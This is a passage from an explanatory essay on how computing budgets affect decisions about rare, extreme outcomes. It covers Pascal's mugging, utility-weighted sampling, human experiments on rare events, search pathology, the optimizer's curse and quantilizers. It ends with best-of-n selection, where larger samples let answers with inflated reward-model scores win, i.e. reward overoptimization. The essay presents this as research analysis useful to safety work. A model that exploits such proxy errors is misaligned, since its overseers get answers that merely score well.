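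This is the reverse of the prediction in the 2014 LessWrong argument that a small budget would keep far-fetched hypotheses from affecting an agent's choices. The prediction does hold for representative sampling. With 1,000 draws, the agent buys the overpriced protection only 0.1 percent of the time, and its error rises with more draws, to 18 percent just below 200,000.

*The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* contains a similar result for insurance against losses that follow a power law. An agent that uses a simplified version of this proposal and draws s samples overvalues the insurance by about 244/s percent, or 244 percent with one sample and 24 percent with ten. The same agent overvalues a $2 Powerball ticket, which is worth about $1 on average. When it takes fewer than four samples, its average estimate is high enough to favour buying the ticket.

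The agent overreacts to the disaster because it divides by the total weight. If it knew that the disaster's exact weight was two in a million and divided by the number of samples instead, a single simulated disaster would give an estimate of −2,000, the worst that any sample could give. A small budget causes overreaction only in agents that know the relative weights but not the exact ones.

### Accurate estimates and good choices

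Lieder and colleagues minimise squared error because the utility an agent loses by choosing badly can't exceed the error in its estimates. But their formulas for bias and variance are large-sample approximations, and they can be far off for the small samples the theory is meant for. In the disaster case with ten samples, the formula gives a bias of −200 utils. The actual bias is about −977,000, almost all of it from the one set of ten in 1,024 that contains only disasters.

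An agent that always estimates the risky action's value as zero, without simulating any outcomes, is off by only 1,000 utils. The half-and-half proposal has a smaller squared error only if the agent takes more than about 40 samples. But an agent that always estimates zero would never buy protection, even at the bargain price.

The reason to simulate disasters on a small budget is therefore that it leads to better choices, and the accuracy of an agent's estimates is a poor guide to how good its choices are. Lieder and colleagues make a similar point about Russian roulette. A single sample from their proposal distribution makes the game look about six times as bad as it is, which helps the agent because the right decision is to decline.

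Under the resource-rational analysis, an agent comparing two options should simulate both together and weight each pair of outcomes by the difference in utility. The agent then spends no time on a disaster that is equally bad whichever option it chooses. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. With two samples weighted this way, it chooses the gamble, the better option, 84 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for two samples drawn by probability alone.

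### Needing the answer in advance

The best proposal distribution depends on the expected gain, which is what the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest replacing the expected gain with the average result of similar past decisions, or with zero if the agent has no relevant experience. Using zero, the agent simulates each outcome in proportion to p × |u|, which they call utility-weighted sampling. This also simplifies the decision, because the agent only has to count the simulated gains and losses and choose based on which are more common.

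In the disaster case, if ordinary outcomes are worth 1 util, changing the reference point from −1,000 to zero makes the agent simulate the disaster about 99.9 percent of the time instead of half the time. This shortcut makes the agent safer on a tiny budget because it almost never misses the danger. But it also prolongs the agent's overreaction, because the estimate stays at −10⁹ until the agent simulates something else, and it needs about 690 samples for an even chance of doing so.

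The shortcut also makes the agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. With one sample, the agent's probability of accepting a gamble is the gamble's expected gains divided by the sum of its expected gains and expected losses.

| Offer | Expected gain | Expected loss | Accepts with one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad gamble | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Bostrom's mugging | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Good gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

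An agent using utility-weighted sampling immediately considers the possibility that Bostrom's mugger is honest, which an agent using representative sampling would almost never do. As the utility-weighted agent takes more samples, it accepts the bad gamble less often, from 2.3 percent of the time with three samples to 0.02 percent with eleven. It also becomes more certain to pay the mugger, as expected utility requires.

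These results assume that the agent can draw outcomes in proportion to p × |u|. If it must first calculate that product for every outcome, it has already done nearly all the calculation needed for the expected utility and has no reason to sample. Lieder and colleagues count only the samples when measuring how much computation the agent uses. They acknowledge that when an agent works from a description of its options, comparing every pair of outcomes becomes computationally impractical as the number of outcomes grows.

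They propose that people rely on memory for everyday decisions. Each experience leaves a trace whose strength depends on how extreme it was, so recalling traces in proportion to their strength produces the right proposal without any calculation. For example, a gambler might have lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If utility equals dollars and the reference point is zero, the single win comes to mind 43 percent of the time. But people can't recall outcomes they have never experienced. Nobody remembers meeting a magician from outside the universe who was telling the truth, and someone who has driven safely 10,000 times probably has no memory of a one-in-a-million crash.

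Lieder and colleagues also mention that an agent could update its reference point after each sample. In the disaster case, it would start from zero, simulate the disaster and move its reference point to −10⁹. The disaster would then be at distance zero, so the next sample would have to be an ordinary outcome. With the right weights, the two samples together give an estimate close to the true value. But they come from different proposal distributions, so to compare their weights the agent needs the average size of the possible gains and losses. Calculating that average is about as hard as calculating the expected gain itself, so the method is still circular.

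Some errors can also grow with the budget. In the version of the model that Lieder and colleagues apply to people, the brain represents utilities relative to the range of possible payoffs, with random noise. Suppose a person can take a sure $1.50 or a 1 percent chance of $100, which is worth only $1 on average. Without noise, 40 percent of simulations would favour the gamble. But losing is only $1.50 worse than the sure payment, which is tiny on a scale of $100, so noise reverses the comparison in almost half of the simulated losses. The advantage of a simulated win is too large for noise to reverse. With the amount of noise in their worked example, 68 percent of simulations favour the gamble, so a person who runs one simulation makes the wrong choice 68 percent of the time. After ten simulations the figure is about 87 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of simulations grows.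 Lieder and colleagues predict that in certain decisions, people's risk preferences will become more biased the more they think.

### A proposal that changes with the budget

Utility-weighted sampling uses the same proposal whether the agent can take two samples or two million. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, argue that an agent should also take its budget into account. Writing d for an outcome's distance from the expected gain, |u − E|, they make its proposal probability proportional to

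p × d × √(1 + 1/(d√s)).

As the number of samples s grows, the square root approaches 1 and the proposal approaches the one Lieder and colleagues derived. When s is small, the square root gives extra weight to outcomes near the average. An agent should therefore shift its simulations from ordinary outcomes toward extreme ones as s grows.

In the disaster case, the ordinary outcome is 1,000 utils from the average, so the correction is negligible even with one sample. The correction matters more if the agent measures utility in units 2,000 times as large. The disaster is then a loss of 500,000 units, and the ordinary outcome is 0.5 units from the average. With these units, the agent simulates the disaster 37 percent of the time if it can take one sample, 48 percent if it can take 100, and nearly 50 percent if it can take 10,000.

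This dependence on units is a weakness, because measuring utility in larger units doesn't change which option is better and so shouldn't change which outcomes an agent simulates. It arises in the derivation, where Nobandegani and colleagues minimise an upper limit on the squared error rather than the squared error itself. That limit applies only if a term related to the variance is large enough in the chosen units. Their formula moves in the right direction for accuracy, since an agent with one sample minimises its squared error by never simulating the disaster. But it doesn't identify the exact best proposal for a small budget, and more accurate estimates could still lead to worse choices.

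They also predict that people choosing between a lottery and its average payoff will behave in qualitatively the same way after one sample as after very many. If so, an agent could change its choice at intermediate budgets and later return to its original one. Someone who compared only very quick decisions with very slow ones would see no effect of thinking time. An agent would not need to know its budget precisely, since the main patterns of risk-taking persisted in their simulations even when the agent expected 10⁸ times as many samples as it got.

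### The best program for a given machine

The metacognitive model adjusts one part of a decision procedure to the computing budget. Under bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian propose, the whole program may differ from one machine to another. A program's value includes the consequences of acting late.

In one example, a machine can use three rules. The fastest takes 2 seconds and gives a decision of quality 0.2, the middle one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. With a deadline of 2 or 4 seconds, the agent should use the fastest rule, and with a deadline of 8 seconds, the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, running the fastest rule and then the middle one gives an expected quality of 0.25, while the slowest rule alone gives 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule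 alone gives 0.455, and no other program does better.

A single design can still work across many budgets. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. In their example, when this program runs on a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of the best program designed for the uncertain deadline. They speculate that good designs will be stable over fairly wide ranges of machine speed, as long as the machine is neither so small that minor changes matter nor so powerful that it can calculate the ideal choice.

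If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, a machine that can simulate only one outcome needs a program that simulates the disaster first. A machine that can simulate ten million outcomes can use representative sampling, without identifying in advance which outcomes matter. The two programs work differently but usually lead to the same choice.

Which program is best also depends on the environments the agent expects. A program that focuses on dangers people describe does well among honest experts and badly among con artists. Bounded optimality ranks programs by their expected value over all the environments they might face, so it doesn't by itself settle whether to pay a mugger. If one environment in 10 quadrillion contains Bostrom's honest magician, that environment adds 100 utils to the expected value of a program that pays, while payments in the other environments subtract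 about 1 util, so the program beats an otherwise identical one that refuses.

### When more thinking is worth its cost

An agent can also decide while working on a problem whether to keep thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable, so real agents have to approximate it.

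This approach selects simulations differently from UCT. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that UCT chooses simulated actions as if their losses were real, so it avoids options that look bad. But simulating a bad action takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so an agent has no reason to avoid simulating the good gamble just because the first thousand simulations each lost 1 util.

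Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. The value of perfect information is how much the agent's choice would improve, on average, if it knew exactly how good each option is. In one of their cases, an agent chooses between an option of known value and one with an unknown chance of success. It should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. This limit is 247 simulations when c is 0.001 utils and 2,497 when c is 0.0001.

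A common shortcut is to stop when no single further computation would improve the decision enough to justify the computing it uses. Hay and colleagues show that this can stop an agent too early, because changing its choice may take several computations. Suppose the known option is worth 0.5 and the other option has succeeded in three of four simulations. One more failure wouldn't change the choice, so an agent using the shortcut would stop, even though three more failures in a row would change it.

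High stakes can justify more thinking, but a large promised payoff alone does not. For an offer the agent can accept or refuse, the value of perfect information is the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from cases where accepting is better, and the expected loss from cases where refusing is better. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", these are 100 utils and 1 util. Knowing the truth would at most save Pascal the contents of his wallet, so thinking is worth no more than 1 util to him, however much the mugger promises.

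The limit is much higher when both choices might have enormous consequences. In the earlier example, the agent faces a million far-fetched hypotheses, half of which favour paying and half refusing. Each side is worth 500 million utils in expectation, so perfect information is worth about that much. At 0.001 utils per computation, the theorem's limit is 500 billion computations on average.

Yudkowsky's mugging has the same structure, because paying might cause the deaths it is supposed to prevent. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives possibly at stake on each side, the limit would exceed any number of computations a physical machine could perform. (The theorem assumes bounded utilities. Without a bound, the value of perfect information can be infinite, and then there is no limit.) An agent could therefore use all its computing time on the mugger's offer without ever paying the five dollars. This would happen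 only if the agent expected further thinking to help it tell which choice was safer. Otherwise, more thinking would have no value, and the agent should stop at once.

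## Experiments on how people treat rare outcomes after few and many samples

An agent with a small computing budget usually overlooks a rare disaster if it uses representative sampling and overreacts to it if it uses utility-weighted sampling. Psychologists have found both errors in people, and which one appears depends largely on whether people read the odds or learn them by trying the options.

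### Reading the odds and drawing samples

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, and each click showed one random payoff from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

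| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

Students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, while those who read the odds chose as if it were more likely. In the third row, the rare outcome is winning nothing. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

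The median sample was only 15 clicks across both buttons. For the 10 percent chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw a win. Across the problems with a rare gain, students chose the option containing it 23 percent of the time if they had seen the gain less often than its probability implied, and 58 percent otherwise. They also relied more on later draws than on earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

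The experiment bears on computing budgets only by analogy, because the students' clicks were not mental simulations. The agent in the 2014 LessWrong argument draws on beliefs it already has, while the students were clicking to find out what the payoffs were. A student who never saw 32 points had no reason to think the prize existed. Students who read the odds are closer to Pascal, who hears about the prize from the mugger, but nobody knows how many outcomes they imagined before choosing.

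### What longer samples changed

If small samples fully explained the gap between the groups, it should close as people see more draws. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, giving students in Basel the same six problems. In one study they multiplied the payments by ten, making a win of 32 points worth about $13, and the students took three times as many draws. In another they required 100 draws per problem. They compared each group with 110 students who read the odds.

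| Draws per problem | Samples without the rare outcome | Gap from students who read the odds | Chose the option with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (median) | 50% | 27 points | 36% |
| 33 (median) | 25% | 13 points | 44% |
| 100 (required) | 10% | 17 points | 51% |

Tripling the sample closed about half the gap, and tripling it again closed no more. But the gap doesn't measure how badly people choose, because those who read the odds also made mistakes, picking the option with the higher average payoff only 47 percent of the time. Students who sampled picked that option more often each time the sample grew, but even with the largest samples they did no better than chance. Mistakes lost them very little, since the averages were close together, such as 3.2 points against 3.

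When two options are this close in average payoff, one more draw can sharply change the choice of even an agent that always picks the option with the higher sample average. After ten draws from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 32 points, the agent has a 65 percent chance of preferring it to a certain 3 points. After eleven draws the chance falls to 30 percent, because a single win no longer lifts the average above 3. After 50 draws it is 57 percent. Students in the experiment took 100 draws, divided between the two options as they wished, and only 40 percent of them chose this gamble.

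The students hadn't simply misjudged how often the rare outcome occurred. After 100 draws, their estimates of the frequencies they had seen were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, and the students tended to overestimate low frequencies.

Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010), in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities*, had the same 40 students choose between a stated sure payment and an unknown gamble after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws from the gamble. The average error in the frequencies they observed fell from 12.3 to 4.1 percentage points, but the gap fell only from 24 points to 20. Poor memory doesn't explain this, because another 40 students who could see every earlier draw on the screen made similar choices. A tendency to repeat earlier choices also explains little of it. Successive choices matched 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a simulated player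 that always followed the average.

Another way to remove the effect of unlucky samples is to have other people read what the samplers saw. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, divided 265 students among three groups. One group sampled, one read the true odds, and one read the frequencies that a partner in the sampling group had seen. The sampling group's choices differed by 18 points from those of the group that read the true odds and by 11 points from those of the group that read partners' frequencies. On these figures, unrepresentative samples account for about 7 of the 18 points. That may be too high, because some partners never saw the rare outcome. Both students then faced a choice such as a certain 0 or a certain 3, and anyone would take the 3, however they learned about it.

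Hertwig and Pleskac also suggest that people stop so early because small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which makes the choice feel easier. In 1,000 randomly generated pairs of gambles, the average payoffs differed by 15.2 points, but after two draws from each gamble the expected difference between the sample averages was 23.1. Stopping early did little harm in these gambles. An agent that followed the sample average picked the better gamble 60 percent of the time after one draw from each and 81 percent after seven, and going from ten draws to twenty added only 2 percentage points. But every winning probability between 0 and 1 was equally common in these pairs, and seven draws would help far less with a one-in-a-million prize.

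Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 data sets and found a smaller average gap of 9.7 points. When one option was safe, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared. In studies that reduced or removed sampling error, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues caution that requiring a fixed number of draws changes how people sample, so they also looked at people whose samples happened to match the true odds closely. They still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data.

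Part of the remaining difference may come from knowing which outcomes are possible. According to *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, people who saw samples of events with no sampling error, and then learned the payoff for each event, chose much like people who read the odds. They gambled on unlikely gains and played safe with likely ones. *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions From Experience* describes four experiments in which 489 people made riskier choices, on average, when they learned the payoffs only after sampling. If knowing the possible outcomes has this effect, a mugger can affect a person's choice by announcing the prize, even if the person has a large and accurate sample of past offers.

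### Whether extreme events come to mind too often

Utility-weighted sampling predicts that people should overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks and compared the remaining answers with official statistics for 37 events. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Estimates were about 160 times too high for murder and about ten times too high for suicide. They were slightly too low for headaches and about half the true figure for moving home.

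However, the most extreme events were also the rarest, and people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and turn to experiments by Christopher Madan and others in which extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common. People chose repeatedly among doors. One door gave 40 points or nothing with equal probability, another took away 40 points or nothing with equal probability, a third always gave 20, and a fourth always took away 20. Afterwards, people more often thought first of the gain or loss of 40 than of the zero behind the same door, and they judged the 40 more frequent. They also gambled more often for gains (45 percent of the time) than to avoid losses (35 percent).

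This is better evidence that extremity itself matters. Utility-weighted sampling with four simulated outcomes predicts 54 and 36 percent for the same choices. In a follow-up, it predicted that people would gamble 31 percent of the time for losses, but they gambled 14 percent of the time. Lieder and colleagues chose four because it fit the choices best, while ten fit best for a separate set of choices between described gambles. Neither number measures how many outcomes people imagined, and the experiments didn't vary people's mental budgets to see whether the bias shrinks as the theory predicts.

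The tendency to overweight extreme outcomes seems to last. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues tested 277 people, with delays of up to seven days between learning about the options and choosing.

It is less clear what makes an outcome extreme. In utility-weighted sampling, an outcome's influence grows with its distance from a reference point, so a mugger gains by promising more. Alternatively, people may give special treatment only to the best and worst outcomes, in which case a mugger whose promise is already the best outcome on offer gains nothing by raising it. Holwerda and Newell, in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, ran two experiments to separate these explanations and found only some evidence for an effect of distance.

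Most of this work also studies rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately, but many real decisions involve outcomes that are both, as Mason, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. When people learn from experience, rarity tends to reduce an outcome's influence and extremity tends to increase it. Results from a 50 percent chance of 40 points therefore can't show which effect would be stronger for a very rare disaster.

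### A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything

*Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018) studied risks closer to such disasters and gave people the odds in writing. In its first experiment, 519 Americans recruited online began with 3,000 to 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and chose between a riskier option with higher gains and a less risky one. For some people, only the riskier option could wipe out all their points, with a probability of around 1 in 1,000. For the others, both options could, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the less risky option and fifteen times that for the riskier one.

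When only one option carried the risk, the test statistics imply that a slight majority, about 56 percent, chose the safe one. When both carried a risk, about 69 percent chose the more dangerous option, although the second risk was tiny and expected value favoured the same option in both versions. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people notice whether a catastrophe is possible but mostly ignore differences between very small probabilities. Once both options have some risk, people compare the gains.

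People's choices also didn't depend on how much they had to lose. The riskier option had a higher expected value than the alternative for people with fewer than 5,000 points and a lower one for people with more, but people with 3,000 points and people with 7,000 chose alike. This fits poorly with utility-weighted sampling, which would give the larger loss more than twice the weight of the smaller one.

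The second experiment, with 485 new participants, made the catastrophes ten times as likely, so the less risky option was better at every starting balance. People still preferred it when it was completely safe and still preferred the riskier option when both could ruin them, though by a smaller margin than before.

Both experiments also asked people to set a policy for 2,000 plays. Fewer than a fifth chose to switch options according to their balance. Among the rest, people in the first experiment again favoured the safe option when there was one and slightly favoured the riskier option when both were dangerous. In the second experiment, people no longer favoured the riskier option, but they didn't favour the less risky one either, although it would have left them about 2,600 points better off on average. Thinking about many plays made people somewhat more cautious but didn't make them sensitive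 to the odds.

The money at stake was very small. In the first experiment, the expected values of a single play of the two options differed by less than 3 points (0.03 cents) at any starting balance. In the second, the difference was under a cent, so ignoring it was hardly careless in either experiment. The policy question is more informative, since 2,600 points were worth 26 cents to people whose base pay was $1.25. Perfors and Van Dam acknowledge that these were not real catastrophes, which would be unethical to impose, and that the phrase "lose everything" may have led people to ignore the numbers. They tested no enormous gains, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to a mugger who promises happy days.

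### People and language models in repeated choices

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with agents built on two small language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times and saw the payoffs of both after each choice. Current models are far more capable, so the results may not apply to them.

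In one task, people and models chose between a certain 0 and a gamble that usually paid 1 point but lost 10 a tenth of the time, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People took the gamble 71 percent of the time and the models 74 to 90 percent, depending on the model and how it received its history. With the signs reversed, the gamble gained 0.1 points on average, but people took it only 28 percent of the time and the models 14 to 49 percent. In both versions, people and models chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight.

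The models and people made their choices in different ways. Across four tasks, always picking the option that paid more in the previous round would have matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices and 67 percent of people's. People were least sensitive to a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again. Horowitz and Plonsky connect this with earlier work suggesting that people look for patterns in the sequence of outcomes.

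The models behaved as if their budget were close to one sample, even when every prompt listed all the earlier payoffs, from which they could have calculated the averages. They mostly avoided the gamble right after it lost 10 points, but had largely gone back to it one round later.

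## Experiments on search programs and language models given more compute

An experimenter can precisely set a program's computing budget, but not a person's. Many programs choose better with a larger budget. Some choose worse, though seldom because of a rare outcome with very high stakes.

### Games in which more search leads to worse moves

UCT can take an extremely long time to find the best option in the D-chain, but the extra search doesn't make its choices worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) looked for games in which extra search does make choices worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. Computer scientists first found this effect in the 1980s in minimax, a search that assumes best play by both sides.

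In Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial two-player games, one player can force a win from each position, and the other has only losing moves. The winning player has one move, placed at random, that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. The winning player cannot make a mistake when γ is 0, and has only one move that doesn't lose when γ is 1.

For γ = 1, Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT suffers from lookahead pathology if its exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), where N is the number of positions it searches. This constant multiplies UCT's bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The threshold is about 330 for 100 positions and 233,000 for 10,000. The usual constant is about 1.4, so the theorem doesn't cover UCT as people normally run it.

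With such a large constant, UCT spreads its search evenly and builds the tree level by level. Suppose each position has two moves and γ is 1. Right after the winning move, all positions are wins for the agent, and right after the losing move, none are. Two moves after that first move, the shares of winning positions are 50 and 25 percent, and three moves after it they are 75 and 62.5 percent. The gap halves with each level while the number of positions doubles, so the deepest and least informative positions dominate each move's average. After ten more levels of search, the two averages differ by half a percentage point. This happens even when UCT evaluates every position perfectly and there are no rare outcomes, so the cause is the averaging.

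The same problem appeared in experiments at much smaller constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, most of them 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They gave UCT's evaluations realistic errors, modelled on the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. They then divided UCT's accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at ten iterations. With γ = 1, more search made UCT less accurate for every exploration constant, number of moves and type of evaluation in the main experiment. With γ = 0.9, this happened mostly with many moves and a lot of exploration, and with γ = 0.5 it almost never happened. Typically, UCT chose well with a tree of about 100 positions and worse with a tree of 10,000.

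Real games may be less vulnerable to pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies within a game, and later positions mostly have rates close to 0 or 1. UCT also showed little pathology in an older family of artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against budget before relying on UCT in a new setting.

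UCT should eventually recover even in these games, because it keeps returning to every position and each game is finite. But a game with two moves per position and 50 levels has about 2 × 10¹⁵ positions. An agent could choose well after searching 100 positions, badly after 10,000, and well again only with an impractically large budget.

### More worlds or more candidate actions

Most of the agents so far have used their budgets to simulate more worlds for a few fixed options. An agent can also use its budget to come up with more options. It generates n candidate actions, scores each one and takes the one with the highest score. Adding candidates doesn't make the scores more accurate, as simulating more worlds does, and it gives the agent more chances to choose an action whose score is too high by mistake.

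Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose several options are all worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 util. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high. For three options, the average excess is 0.85 utils, according to a passage from Smith and Winkler in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*. It rises to about 1.5 utils for ten options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

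The agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because the options are equally good. It does lose if it also has a better option whose value it knows, such as a sure 2 utils.

| Candidates | Average overestimate of the best-looking one | Gives up the sure 2 utils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | nearly 100% |

Here a larger budget makes the agent's choice steadily worse, although no outcome is rare or extreme. If the agent instead simulates four times as many worlds for each candidate, its errors halve. With 100 candidates, it then gives up the sure 2 utils only 0.3 percent of the time.

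Rare outcomes can add to the problem. An agent with 1,000 draws accepts the bad gamble, with its one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵ utils, only 0.1 percent of the time. If it considers 1,000 such gambles and spends 1,000 draws on each, it has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one win. If it sees a win in one of them, that gamble will seem worth about 100 utils, and the agent will take it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already believed about such options. Suppose the true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 util. If an option is estimated at 3 utils and the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the agent should expect only 1.5 utils. If another option is estimated at 4 utils but the error has a standard deviation of 3, the agent should expect only 0.4, so the correction reverses their order. When the prior beliefs are right,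 the agent is no longer disappointed on average, however many options it considers.

The curse is also weaker when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

### A limit on the damage from selection

Suppose an agent draws n candidate actions from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place, and chooses the one with the highest score. This method is useful for safety because, however wrong the scores are, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The agent can choose an action only if it draws it, and its chance of drawing an action at least once in n tries is at most n times its chance in one try.

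The researcher Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, a decision rule with the same kind of limit. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of acting on the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this limit on cost.

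Choosing the best of n draws has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the protection weakens as the budget grows. Suppose a disastrous action has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, and the agent mistakenly gives it the highest score. The agent takes that action about once in 100,000 decisions with ten draws, about once in 1,000 with 1,000 draws, and 63 percent of the time with a million draws.

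An agent could instead keep q fixed at one tenth, drawing n candidates and picking at random from the top tenth. The disaster would then never become more than ten times as likely, at any budget. Extra computing would only let the agent estimate more precisely where the top tenth begins. In the limit it would still choose at random from the top tenth, so it would usually pass up the highest-scoring action.

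The guarantee depends on a sensible base distribution, and Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the increase in risk it allows can multiply over a sequence. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, each with a 10 percent chance under the base distribution, for a one-in-a-million chance overall. If the required step is exactly the top tenth of actions each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is certain to take all six. An agent that chooses the best of ten candidates at each step completes the sequence 7.6 percent of the time.

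### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often use best-of-n selection with language models. The language model writes n answers to the same question, a second model, called a reward model, scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model to predict which answers people prefer, so its scores only approximate an answer's quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the real quality of the selected answer changes as n, the number of answers sampled, grows. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they selected answers with a smaller model, quality as scored by the large model first rose and then fell. The gain followed the formula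 d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gain declines slowly because d grows slowly. If the gain peaks at n = 100, the formula implies that 92 percent of it remains at n = 1,000 and 56 percent at n = 60,000. The gain disappears at about five million answers.

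The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain this decline. Suppose real quality and the error in the score are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten answers then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The score is twice the quality in both cases, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the error must have a different distribution, or depend on the answer's quality or on how hard the program selects for high scores.

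A few very large errors would be enough. Suppose the scores are exactly right except for one answer in 1,000, which gets an enormous score although its quality is only average.

| Answers | Returns a wrongly scored answer | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost always | 0 |

The chance of finding a wrongly scored answer follows the same formula as the chance of finding a mugger's world, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The problem here comes from errors in the score, so a perfectly accurate reward model would remove it even if the stakes stayed the same.

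Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a formal version of this idea. Their upper bound on the quality lost by best-of-n selection has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a good one. The second is proportional to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, so it doubles when n quadruples. They also construct problems in which the loss grows at about this rate.

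A reward model can be very accurate on average and still fail in this way. Suppose it overrates one answer in a million by a full point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores every other answer correctly. Its typical error ε is 0.001. When the program chooses among a million answers, ε√n is 1, and the program returns an overrated answer 63 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" alternative that selects an answer at random, weighting each one by how far its score exceeds a threshold. A parameter that doesn't depend on n limits how much more likely any answer can become, much like a quantilizer with a fixed q. They prove that the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

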